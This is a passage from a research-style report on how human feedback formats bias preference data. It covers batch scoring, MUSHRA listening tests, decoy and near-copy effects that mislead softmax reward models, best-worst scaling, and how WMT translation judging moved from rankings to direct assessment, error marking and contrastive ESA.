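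This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare prompts using absolute scores. In a batch without ties, the rank values always average 0.5, and adding the same amount to every output's quality leaves the range values unchanged. If annotators followed the formula exactly, four terrible answers would get the same scores as four excellent answers with the same spacing, so the scores, like rankings, would not show how good the batch was overall. Real annotators remember other answers and have some idea of what a decent one looks like, so their scores probably lose only part of this information.

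People rate the same thing differently when only its rank changes. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) gave students 11 possible waiting times for feedback on their work and asked them to mark on a five-point scale how far they would agree that each was prompt. Two versions of the list ran from 9 to 63 days and had the same average, but 23 days was the second shortest wait in one and the fifth shortest in the other. Students were less satisfied with 23 days when it was the fifth shortest. This happened even though they were given the exact wait, whereas an annotator has to estimate the quality of an answer as well as rate it.

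A researcher can't easily undo the effect with a formula, because people differ in how much weight they give to range and rank. Tripp and Brown had students rate their satisfaction with each of 69 payments after showing them a chart of all the amounts. Of the 37 students whose data they kept, 21 gave ratings best described by a mixture of range and rank, eight by range alone and eight by rank alone.

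People may need only a few items to set a scale. In *Early impressions count* (Zhang, Kemp and Grace, 2026), 27 people sorted whole numbers into five ordered categories, one at a time, without knowing how large the numbers would get. The average number in each category was about the same after 5 or 10 items as after 30. The screen displayed these averages as they changed, which may have helped people stay consistent, and whole numbers are much easier to sort than model outputs. But if the finding carries over to model outputs, a batch of five is large enough for raters to form a scale specific to that batch.

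### Absolute scores in listening tests

Audio engineers have used joint absolute scoring for decades. In the standard test, MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchors), a listener switches between several versions of a recording and scores each from 0 to 100 on a scale labeled from "bad" to "excellent". One version is the unprocessed original, which the listener has to find among the others. At least two more, the anchors, are deliberately muffled copies that give every test the same low and middle points of comparison.

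Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, describes several biases in such tests. With range-equalizing bias, listeners spread their scores over the whole scale however similar the recordings are. With stimulus spacing bias, they space their scores too evenly, so a cluster of similar recordings takes up more of the scale than it should. The anchors and the original are included partly to control range-equalizing bias, because they keep the true range the same from one test to the next, but they don't prevent stimulus spacing bias.

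Zieliński measured the spacing bias with a 20-second jazz-rock excerpt, which he degraded by removing sound above various frequencies. Half of his 120 listeners heard 11 versions that were mostly good, and the other half heard 11 that were mostly poor. Both sets included the original, the same two anchors and three other shared versions. The anchor with everything above 7 kHz removed scored 27.3 points higher on a 100-point scale in the mostly poor set than in the mostly good one.

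Range–frequency theory predicts a gap of about this size. The middle anchor had the same range value in both sets because the best and worst versions were the same. But it was better than seven of the ten other versions in the poor set and only two of the ten in the good set, so its rank values were 0.7 and 0.2. With equal weights on range and rank, the predicted gap is 25 points.

Zieliński had suspected that the interface contributed to the bias, because listeners who saw a slider for every version might rank the sliders first and then feel uncomfortable leaving several of them close together. He gave half the listeners in each group a single slider that showed only the score for the version they were playing, but the bias was no smaller. If annotators of model outputs behave similarly, hiding their earlier scores won't make the ratings independent while they can still read the other outputs.

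The experiment varied one aspect of quality in one recording, and its listeners were beginners, whereas MUSHRA calls for experienced ones. The bias may therefore not be the same size for text. But Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI noticed something similar in an early version of their 2019 project, when labelers rated text from 1 to 10. They reported that the scores drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the changing outputs.

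A developer could copy MUSHRA by adding one excellent and one poor answer to every batch. In the worked example, fixing the ends of the range this way reduces the difference in X's score from 3.3 points to 1.5. But someone has to write or choose the two answers for each prompt, and annotators have to read them. Many prompts also have no perfect answer to use as MUSHRA uses the original recording. Audio engineers have the same problem when no original exists, and *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a separate procedure for those cases.

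A cheaper solution is to have raters score each output on its own before they see the batch, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If a project collects only scores given with the whole batch in view, the order within each batch is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, and raters may have spaced the scores more evenly than the outputs differ in quality.

### When a third output changes the choice between two

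Asking for a choice or a ranking avoids the rating scale, but the softmax and Plackett–Luce formulas assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of picking A over B are the same in every batch that contains both. People often violate this assumption. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) names three effects that have been central to research on these violations.

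In the earlier example of a user asking what to check before buying a used car, suppose answer A lists nine checks in 400 words, answer B lists six in 150, and annotators who see only these two are evenly split. The effect of a third answer depends on how it compares with A and B.

| Third answer | How it compares with A | Expected change | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight checks in 450 words | Worse in both respects | A gains on B | Attraction effect |
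| The same nine checks, reworded | Practically a copy | A loses to B | Similarity effect |
| Fourteen checks in 900 words | More thorough but longer | A gains on B | Compromise effect |

Suppose annotators are choosing between A, a thorough answer, and B, a shorter one, when a third answer is added. In the attraction effect, the third answer is a decoy. A is both shorter and more thorough than the decoy, while B is shorter but less thorough, so an undecided annotator has an easy argument for A. In the similarity effect, the third answer is a copy of A. Annotators who like thorough answers split between A and the copy, while those who like short answers still choose B. In the compromise effect, the third answer makes A the middle option, which is easier to defend than either extreme.

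An attraction effect can raise the share of annotators who pick A above the original 50%. No set of rewards in a softmax can reproduce this increase, because each added output lowers the probability of all the others.

Batches of model outputs probably contain many decoys and near copies, since developers often sample several outputs from one model. But the attraction effect may be weak in ordinary text. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated it in 1982 with products described by two numbers, such as price and quality. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) notes that the effect seemed large and easy to replicate until later research raised doubts about its scope. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described the options, but mostly not when people looked at pictures or tasted the products. Sybil Yang and Michael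 Lynn reported many more failures to find it the same year. In 2021 Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett found no effect when people chose between films.

Huber and his colleagues replied in 2014 that the effect depends on people noticing that one option is better than the decoy in every respect and not already having a strong preference. Both conditions are plausible for two rows of numbers but less likely to hold for three long answers, because an annotator may never notice that one of them has every strength of another plus an extra one.

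Evidence also suggests that the effects aren't limited to shopping. Trueblood et al. found all three when people judged which of several rectangles was largest. But five years later, Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found that a decoy could make people less likely to choose the similar, better rectangle, depending partly on how the shapes were arranged. A decoy among model outputs might make annotators more likely to choose the similar, better output, less likely to choose it, or neither.

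The effect of a third output may also depend on whether labelers choose between outputs or put a price on them. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* argues that people who name a price compare an option with things outside the set, such as the prices of similar goods, and that this weakens the influence of the other options. The amounts of money that Whitfill and Slocum collected might therefore be less sensitive to a third output than choices are, although their labelers had no market price for a chatbot answer. Two of the studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) showed that a third option can also alter the reversals Hsee found between joint and separate evaluation.

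### How near copies mislead a reward model

The similarity effect is harder to dismiss because it can arise among rational annotators whose tastes differ. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three guesses at somebody's favorite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they split evenly when the options are "dog" and "cat". When "feline" is added, dog lovers still choose "dog", so it should keep its 50%, and the other two should get 25% each. A softmax over equal rewards predicts a third for each.

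The error becomes harmful when a researcher infers rewards from choices. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of annotators prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another. Each annotator chooses among two messages of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The 60% split evenly between the two popular messages, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the unpopular one gets 40%. A softmax fitted to these choices gives the unpopular message a reward about 0.29 higher than either popular one. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward the kind of message that most people like less.

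Votes can't split in the same way when raters compare pairs. A pair that contains both kinds of message has exactly one of each, so the popular kind wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. A pair with two messages of the same kind gives no evidence about which kind is better.

Xu and colleagues derive how large the majority has to be. Suppose the language model produces the popular kind of message with probability z, and the researcher fills each batch by sampling K messages from it. Best-of-K training then favors the unpopular kind if the share of annotators who like the popular kind is below

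(z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)

This is the average proportion of popular messages in batches that contain both kinds. The popular kind has to win more often than this to earn a higher reward. When K is 2, the formula gives 50% whatever z is, so a simple majority is enough. If 80% of the model's outputs are popular, the threshold rises to 60% for batches of three, 66% for four and 77% for nine. The better the language model is at producing what most people like, the more likely larger batches are to mislead the reward model.

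The proof assumes that there are only two kinds of message and that annotators don't care which message of their favorite kind they get. To check that the problem arises with real text, Xu and colleagues used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to give a short "no", and GPT-4, which added a detail about Oppenheimer's work. The researchers also used GPT-4 to play the annotators, asking it for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time.

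A reward model trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new cases. When trained on batches of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than guessing, even though the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. Each GPT-4 answer won only about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer won 30%, so the softmax treated the short GPT-3.5 answer as the better one.

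This experiment used a single prompt, though the paper reports similar results with others, and the researchers built the opposing tastes and the three near copies into the data. It therefore shows that this failure can happen in a trained reward model, but not how often. The risk is greatest when a batch contains several similar outputs and annotators disagree about what they want. If everyone prefers the same kind of answer, that kind wins every time and near copies do little harm.

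Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but warn that it could have other flaws. The usual conversion, which pairs the winner with each loser, doesn't solve the problem in their example. If 100 annotators each see one short answer and three informative ones, and 30 choose the short answer, those 30 choices produce 90 pairs in which it beats an informative answer. The other 70 choices produce only 70 pairs in which an informative answer beats the short one, because the rest of their pairs compare informative answers with each other. The short answer therefore wins 56% of the pairs that include it, although most annotators like it least.

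Full rankings solve the vote-splitting problem. The 70 annotators who prefer informative answers would rank all three above the short one, producing 210 pairs against 90 from the other 30 annotators, so informative answers win 70% of the pairs. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings also puts the informative answers ahead, but it overstates their lead, predicting that they would win about 80% of pairs. Removing near copies before annotators see the batch is another remedy, and it also saves them reading time.

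Comparing outputs in pairs doesn't give complete protection either. Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly so that the probabilities of its outputs match people's choices. Xu and colleagues show that one of these methods, inclusive learning, can fail on pairs. In their example, 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can express in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can express in 100 ways. The method matches the probabilities of individual messages, so the second idea gains from having more wordings, and the trained model expresses the more popular idea only about 13% of the time. Long answers usually have more possible wordings than short ones, so the researchers expect this error to favor long answers.

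### Best, best and worst, or a full ranking

A researcher who shows people several outputs together must decide how much to ask about them. The smallest request is to pick the best output, and the largest is to rank them all. Best–worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, falls between the two. People pick the best and worst items and leave the rest unordered.

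If an annotator picks A as the best of four outputs and D as the worst, a researcher knows the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. The table gives the number of pairs each answer settles, the most information it can carry, and the number of comparisons an efficient annotator might need to make.

| Request | Pairs settled, K = 4 | Bits, at most | Comparisons | Pairs settled, K = 9 | Bits, at most | Comparisons |
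|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 of 6 | 2.0 | 3 | 8 of 36 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Best and worst | 5 of 6 | 3.6 | 4 | 15 of 36 | 6.2 | 12 |
| Full ranking | 6 of 6 | 4.6 | 5 | 36 of 36 | 18.5 | 19 |

With four outputs, picking the worst as well as the best takes one extra comparison and settles two more pairs. With nine, best–worst scaling leaves more than half of the pairs unsettled. But the unsettled pairs are all between middling outputs, which annotators find hardest to order reliably, so the loss may be smaller than it looks in the table.

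Asking for the worst output also corrects the error in Xu and colleagues' example. A common score for best–worst data is the share of times people chose an item as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. The short answer is best for 30% of annotators and worst for 70%, so it scores −0.4. Each informative answer is best about 23% of the time and worst 10%, so it scores about +0.13.

Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with ratings in their 2017 paper *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, both by rating each term on a nine-point scale and by picking the most positive and most negative of four terms. The researchers repeatedly split each set of answers in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. With the same total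 number of answers, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and the difference was larger with less data. Three best–worst answers per term gave about the same reliability as ten ratings per term.

The best–worst format used 70% fewer answers than the ratings but required slightly more reading. Each best–worst answer covers four terms and each rating covers one, so with three best–worst answers per term, workers read 12 terms for every term in the list, compared with 10 for the ratings. Reading a word takes almost no time, so counting answers makes sense for this task. If the items were model outputs of several hundred words, reading would take up most of the time and the advantage could disappear, although sharing one prompt across four outputs would recover some of it. The experiment also can't show that four items are better than two, because the formats it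 compares differ in both the number of items and the kind of answer.

Exam researchers have tested larger batches of long texts. In 2005 Tom Bramley described a method in which judges ranked packs of ten exam scripts from different years, to find which marks on each year's test represented the same standard. Ranking ten scripts gives 45 pairwise comparisons, and a judge making them separately would have to pick up each script nine times. Bramley's judges could read each script once, but they had to remember all ten well enough to order them. As with rankings of model outputs, the comparisons derived from a ranking are not independent judgments. Later studies used packs of as few as three scripts, which are easier to remember but give only three comparisons.

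In 2014 Yigal Attali, then at the testing organization ETS, had graders either rank essays in sets of five or score them in the usual way. Results varied between the two writing tasks and with the scoring method, but overall, ranking was about as reliable and valid as rating. Attali used an automated score to group essays of similar quality, which made the ranking harder but more informative. His study shows that people can rank five pieces of extended writing without an obvious loss of quality, but not whether they would have done better with pairs.

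### Does judging get worse as the batch grows?

In Ziegler and colleagues' study, labelers choosing the best of four outputs agreed with one another 38% of the time on which story continuation was the most positive and 46% of the time on which summary was best. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. If every batch had one true favorite, and people who missed it were equally likely to pick any of the other three, the researchers would have picked the favorite about 76% of the time. The labelers would have picked it 56% of the time for continuations and 65% for summaries.

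These errors may not be due to the batch size. The story continuations were only 24 tokens long, or roughly 20 words, so four were easy to keep in mind. They also came from a single model, which made many of them about equally good. People would have disagreed about equally good outputs in pairwise comparisons too, but the researchers didn't collect any from the same people to check.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) let people compare groups of short videos of a simulated robot learning to move. The interface arranged all the videos in a circular chart with similar movements next to each other. A user selected two groups, removed any videos that didn't belong, and chose the group that came closer to the desired behavior. The program turned that choice into several pairwise preferences. For groups of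 six and eight videos, it recorded eight preferences, enough to use every video at least once.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairs. They used each for seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained the robot after every round. On average, they produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface. Kompatscher and colleagues knew the simulation's true reward, so they could count mistakes, which made up 10.8% of the preferences from groups and 12.8% of those from pairs. In seven of the ten sessions, the group interface led to a robot that moved better. The average reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

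The 86.7% refers to pairs that the program derived from users' choices, and a user who compares two groups of eight makes only one judgment. In a simulation of the same method, Kompatscher and colleagues limited every format to the same number of derived preferences. When the program chose the groups, group comparisons produced significantly worse results than ordinary pairs. The advantage of group comparisons had come from quantity, and each derived preference was less useful than a direct one. When the simulated user chose the groups to cover the whole range from bad behavior to good, group comparisons scored higher than pairs, although the difference could have been due to chance.

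So the benefit may have come more from the map and the freedom to choose what to compare than from seeing many items together. Users also rated the interface as harder to use than pairwise comparison, and one of the most successful participants called it "more cognitively demanding".

Simulated movements are also easier to judge in large groups than long written answers are. A person can see within seconds that a robot has fallen over, and can take in several such clips almost at a glance. Reading eight long answers takes much longer, and a chart of how they cluster would not show which one contains a false claim. Kompatscher and colleagues expect their design to scale poorly to language models, whose range of behavior is much larger, and they recommend fewer than 200 items per round even for robots.

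None of these experiments had people judge long text while varying only the batch size. Kiritchenko and Mohammad changed both the number of items and the kind of answer, Attali compared ranking with rating, and the robot study changed nearly everything about the interface. Machine translation evaluators had people rank five outputs at once for years, but the outputs were mostly single sentences. The usual advice that annotators can handle about four long outputs therefore rests on experience and calculations of reading time.

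The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to rank long answers from the same pool in batches of two, four or eight, with some pairs of answers appearing in batches of every size. If annotators got those pairs wrong more often in larger batches, or reversed their judgments more often when shown the pairs again a week later, the increase would measure how much less reliable judgments become as lists get longer. The researchers would also have to record the time spent, because an annotator who skims eight answers may seem efficient.

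## How machine translation evaluation has switched between formats

Machine translation researchers tested feedback formats at scale well before anyone trained chatbots on preference data. In WMT, a yearly contest held since 2006 (first as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, now as the Conference on Machine Translation), teams translate the same unseen texts and people judge the results. The organizers have changed the judging format several times, and in 2026 they went back to showing several translations together.

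| Years | Format | Translations in view | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Adequacy and fluency | About five | Two scores from 1 to 5 for each |
| 2007–2016 | Relative ranking | Up to five | An order, with ties allowed |
| 2016–2023 | Direct assessment | One | A score from 0 to 100 |
| From 2021, for some languages | Expert error marking (MQM) | One | Errors, each with a category and a severity |
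| 2024–2025 | Error span annotation (ESA) | One | Errors with a severity, then a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Several | The same, for each translation |

Researchers use human judgments to decide which translation systems win and to train and test automatic evaluators. These evaluators predict how people would judge a translation, which is much the same job a reward model does.

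### From scores to rankings

In the first WMT contest, annotators scored each translation for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and fluency (how well it read). *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) shows a form that listed five systems together, each with its own pair of scales. WMT therefore started by having annotators give absolute scores to several outputs shown together.

In 2007 the organizers compared three kinds of judgment: fluency and adequacy scores, rankings of whole sentences, and rankings of short phrases taken from the sentences. They looked at how long each took, how well annotators agreed with each other, and how well each annotator agreed with themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.25 for fluency scores, 0.23 for adequacy scores and 0.37 for sentence rankings.

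Two people can disagree in more ways on a five-point scale than on which of two sentences is better, so the organizers also converted the scores to rankings. Kappa then rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy, still lower than for the direct rankings. Annotators saw several translations in both formats, so the number shown doesn't explain the difference. But the question did change, because annotators scored meaning and style separately and ranked each translation as a whole.

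Phrase rankings scored highest, at 0.54. According to Koehn's slides, they were tried because long sentences are hard to rank, since systems make mistakes in different places. For example, one translation might get the verb wrong while another drops a clause, and annotators weigh these errors differently. Ranking a single phrase avoids this problem but doesn't show which whole sentence is better. WMT made sentence ranking its main format for the next decade.

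### Turning five-way rankings into system scores

A language pair could have a dozen or more competing systems, so each five-way ranking covered only some of them. The organizers had to combine thousands of these partial rankings into one results table. They disagreed with other researchers about how to do this, and they also changed their own method.

They first disagreed about ties. For several years, a system's score was the percentage of its comparisons in which it was better than the other system or tied with it. Suppose two systems each take part in 100 comparisons:

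| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties count as wins | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| System B | 65 | 5 | 30 | 70% | 68% |

System A leads if ties count as wins, but System B leads if ties are ignored. Counting ties as wins rewards a system for resembling its competitors, since near-identical translations often tie. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) criticized this practice in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, and WMT soon left ties out of the score. But ignoring ties discards good evidence that System A, which tied half the time, is about as good as its competitors.

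The other dispute was about how a system's opponents affect its score. Suppose system C beats strong systems 40% of the time and weak ones 80%, while system D does better against both, at 45% and 85%. If 80% of C's comparisons are with weak systems and 80% of D's are with strong ones, C wins 72% overall and D wins 53%. In 2013 WMT began calculating each system's winning rate against each opponent separately and averaging those rates, which gives C 60% and D 65%.

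A year later it adopted TrueSkill, a method Microsoft had developed to match players of online games. TrueSkill gives each system an estimated skill and an uncertainty, and updates both after every comparison, so a win over a strong system counts for more. The drawback, as *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that the result is a hidden quantity inside a statistical model. Unlike an average score of 80 out of 100, a TrueSkill rating is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

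These choices changed the results. Applying a different method to the same human judgments from 25 contests in 2010 and 2011 produced some rankings that were surprisingly different from the published ones.

Some researchers thought from the start that five translations were too many to judge at once. According to the survey *Manual Metrics*, David Vilar and colleagues argued in 2007 for comparing two systems at a time, because it led to higher agreement. But Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) noted that agreement between annotators on pairwise comparisons was not particularly high, and was low even when the same judge saw the same pair twice.

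### Direct assessment

Rankings measured only relative quality, so they also couldn't show whether machine translation was improving. Yvette Graham and her colleagues proposed returning to scores, in a format they called direct assessment. Unlike before, annotators would rate one translation at a time, on a slider from 0 to 100 instead of a five-point scale, and the researchers would use statistics to deal with careless and inconsistent annotators. WMT ran direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and switched to it in 2017.

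Many of the annotators were anonymous crowdworkers, so the method begins by filtering out unreliable ones. Researchers replace a phrase in some of the translations with unrelated words, then show the same worker both the original and damaged versions, far enough apart that the worker is unlikely to connect them. A careful worker gives the damaged version a lower score. Someone who moves the slider at random would score the damaged version lower in at least nine of ten pairs only about 1% of the time. Researchers keep a worker's scores only if a significance test shows that the worker scored the damaged versions lower.

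This test catches people who aren't reading. It is only weak evidence that a worker can tell a good translation from a slightly better one, because the damage is much more obvious than most differences between current systems.

Researchers then standardize each remaining worker's scores to remove differences in leniency and spread. A system's result is its average standardized score across many sentences, which doesn't require a TrueSkill model. This method depends on each worker having seen a fair mix of systems.

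Direct assessment needed 15 or more judgments for each item, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Averaging 15 independent scores reduces random error by a factor of almost four. Collecting that many scores is affordable for a few hundred sentences but not for a preference dataset with tens of thousands of outputs. Averaging also doesn't remove shared errors, such as the carry-over that Mathur and colleagues found between consecutive scores.

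As translation systems improved, direct assessment began ranking high-quality human translations below machine output. A crowdworker who spends a few seconds on an isolated sentence may reward a machine translation for reading smoothly even when it gets a detail wrong. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators judge some of the same material with the whole document in view, and they ranked the human translations above the machine output.

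### Marking errors

Freitag's team used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which WMT took up in 2021. MQM annotators highlight each error, give it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and mark it as major or minor. A formula then calculates a score from the errors. In a common version, a major error adds five penalty points and a minor error adds one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7. Two annotators who reach different totals can compare their highlights to see why, which they can't do with slider scores of 83 and 71.

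The format is slow and needs trained annotators. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, count 36 subcategories in the core version and about 200 in the full one, some of which overlap. They also consider two levels of severity too few for systems whose errors are mostly small. Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may still disagree about where the error starts, its type and its severity.

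Error span annotation (ESA), WMT's main method in 2024, is a compromise between detailed error annotation and a single overall score. Annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without categorizing them, then score the translation from 0 to 100. The score determines the system's rank, and the highlighting is mostly meant to make annotators look for errors before scoring. Popov and colleagues cite median times of 34 seconds per segment (a sentence or paragraph) for ESA and 49 for MQM. They doubt that either is long enough to find subtle errors.

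In 2025 WMT used ESA for most languages and MQM for two language pairs. Two people annotated every ESA segment. The organizers dropped the damaged-translation checks, which they considered expensive and unreliable, and instead had all the annotators for a language complete the same task. On that task, the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. Annotators in some languages spent four times as long on a segment as in others, but neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement. This range under one protocol suggests that the choice of annotators can matter more than the format.

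### The same translations in three formats

Year-to-year changes at WMT can't settle which format is best, since the systems, annotators and texts changed too. Song and colleagues held more of this constant. They took news translations from the 2023 contest, 377 Chinese–English segments and 104 longer English–German ones, and had professional translators judge them in three ways:

- single marking, which is ordinary MQM with one translation in view
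- side-by-side marking, which is MQM with two translations of the same text in view
- simple comparison, in which annotators see two translations and say whether one is better, much better or about the same, without marking errors

The same three annotators judged a given document in all three formats. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of systems that an automatic evaluator could not clearly separate. These are hard cases, so low agreement is expected, and the results don't show how the formats perform when one output is obviously better.

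To compare agreement fairly, Song and colleagues reduced every judgment to first translation better, second better, or tie. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
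| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Side-by-side marking had the highest agreement in both languages, but its lead was clear only in English–German. Simple comparison barely improved on single marking, by 0.020 and 0.006, which suggests that seeing two outputs together is not enough to make people agree. Agreement rose more when annotators saw two translations and also marked errors. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators who only pick a winner have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once, and that people do this differently. Agreement in the side-by-side formats was highest on the shortest segments, which fits that explanation.

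The Chinese–English figures exclude one of the eight annotators, who marked far more errors than the others. Removing every segment this person had worked on cut the data from 377 segments to 220, a loss of over 40%. When a small group of experts judges everything, one unusual annotator can affect much of the data.

The biggest effect was on consistency. Two systems often make the same mistake, and an annotator should mark it in both translations. When annotators saw one translation at a time, they did this only 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. In the single format, a system could therefore lose to another because an annotator noticed a shared error in only one of the two translations. This inconsistency also helps explain the low rate of ties, since one extra minor error turns a tie into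 a loss.

Consistency also rose between translations that annotators had not seen together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Song and colleagues think working with pairs may have sharpened annotators' standards in general. But the annotators did the single markings in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, when they had another year of experience and had already read these translations once. That would have raised consistency whichever format came second.

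If experience and familiarity account for the whole rise in consistency among translations seen apart, then the additional rise among translations seen together is due to the display. By this rough estimate, the display adds about 21 percentage points in Chinese–English and 16 in English–German, which is still a large effect. More consistent annotations aren't necessarily more accurate, though, since an annotator can wrongly mark the same phrase in both translations.

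There is some evidence that the extra errors were real. In Chinese–English, annotators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side. Part of the increase came from annotators putting the same errors in a different category, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked when viewing translations one at a time.

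All three formats ranked the Chinese–English systems in the same order. In English–German, simple comparison reversed one pair, but the difference between those two systems was small enough to be chance. Song and colleagues estimate that simple comparison costs about a third less than single marking. They conclude that it is a cheap way to rank systems, but that its many ties make it poor at detecting subtle differences.

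Their own significance tests only partly support the second half of that conclusion. At the usual 5% level, simple comparison separated eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each of the marking formats separated six. Simple comparison separated two Chinese–English pairs that single marking did not. Those differences might reflect better overall quality, which a list of errors can miss, or a less useful preference that annotators share, such as for a certain style. Without an outside standard of quality, it is impossible to tell which from the data.

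Annotators marked errors in GPT-4's German translations twice, once side by side with another system's output and once side by side with a human translation. GPT-4's standardized scores were almost identical, at −0.29 and −0.31. Marking errors may keep the neighboring translation from affecting the score, because an error still counts as an error regardless of what the other translation contains.

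### Back to several translations at once

Zouhar and colleagues extended ESA to more than two translations. In contrastive ESA, an annotator sees several translations of a document in columns, highlights the errors in each and scores each in steps of five. Every part of the scale has a written description. A score between 65 and 80, for example, means that the translation needs light proofreading. Annotators can also change earlier answers.

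In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten English–Japanese translations of each of 38 documents, which were one to four long paragraphs each. The researchers added two duplicates so that the 12 translations would divide evenly into screens of one, two, three or four. This design comes closer than earlier work to varying only the number of long texts shown at once.

| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
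|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 78 | 55 | 54 | 59 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per marked error | 41 | 42 | 35 | 38 |
| Gap between two annotators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Gap between one annotator's repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations together. Rating three together took 31% less time than rating one at a time, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation was 17 points instead of 20. When asked for the most translations they could handle at once, two annotators said two, three said three and one said four.

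Several results weaken the case for showing annotators three translations at once. Nearly all the time saved came from going from one translation to two. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found in Chinese–English, so part of the saving may come from less thorough work. The time per marked error fell by only 13%. Annotators agreed with themselves slightly less with three translations than with one, and most with four. For news texts, showing three translations took about half as long per segment as showing one, but it saved no time for social media posts, which came with screenshots.

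In a smaller experiment where annotators saw one translation at a time, rewriting the instructions and the scale alone reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points. That improvement was nearly as large as the one from showing three translations instead of one, which is another reason for caution.

Seeing other translations had little effect on the scores. A translation scored only about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the screen, whereas Zieliński's listeners changed their scores for the same sound by 27 points. His sets were deliberately lopsided, while these were random, and translators also have the source text and a written scale to refer to. Half a point can still matter when ranking the best systems, since Gemini 2.5 Pro led the next system by 0.6 points with three translations on screen.

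The overall level of the scores shifted more, with every system scoring 2 to 11 points higher when it appeared with others. The professional human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. In earlier years, automatic evaluators decided which systems were good enough for people to judge. This time the organizers planned to have people judge almost all of the systems, and to save effort by concentrating on the best. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can work. After a warm-up round, a program picks the next system to judge with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With four systems, the leader gets 48% of the new judgments and the others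 get 24%, 16% and 12%.

That makes the comparison unfair, because the systems are no longer scored on the same texts. Suppose system P scores 90 on an easy text and 60 on a hard one, and system Q is scored only on the hard one and gets 65. P's average is 75 and Q's is 65, although Q did better on the only text they share. Evaluators can correct for this by assuming that each score is the system's quality plus an adjustment for the text, and filling in the missing scores. Q would then get an estimated 95 on the easy text and an average of 80.

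This correction accounts for differences between texts, but not for which systems' outputs appear beside each other. As the program drops weak systems, strong ones appear together more often, so random placement no longer cancels the half-point penalty. This is a milder form of the earlier dispute over which systems appeared together.

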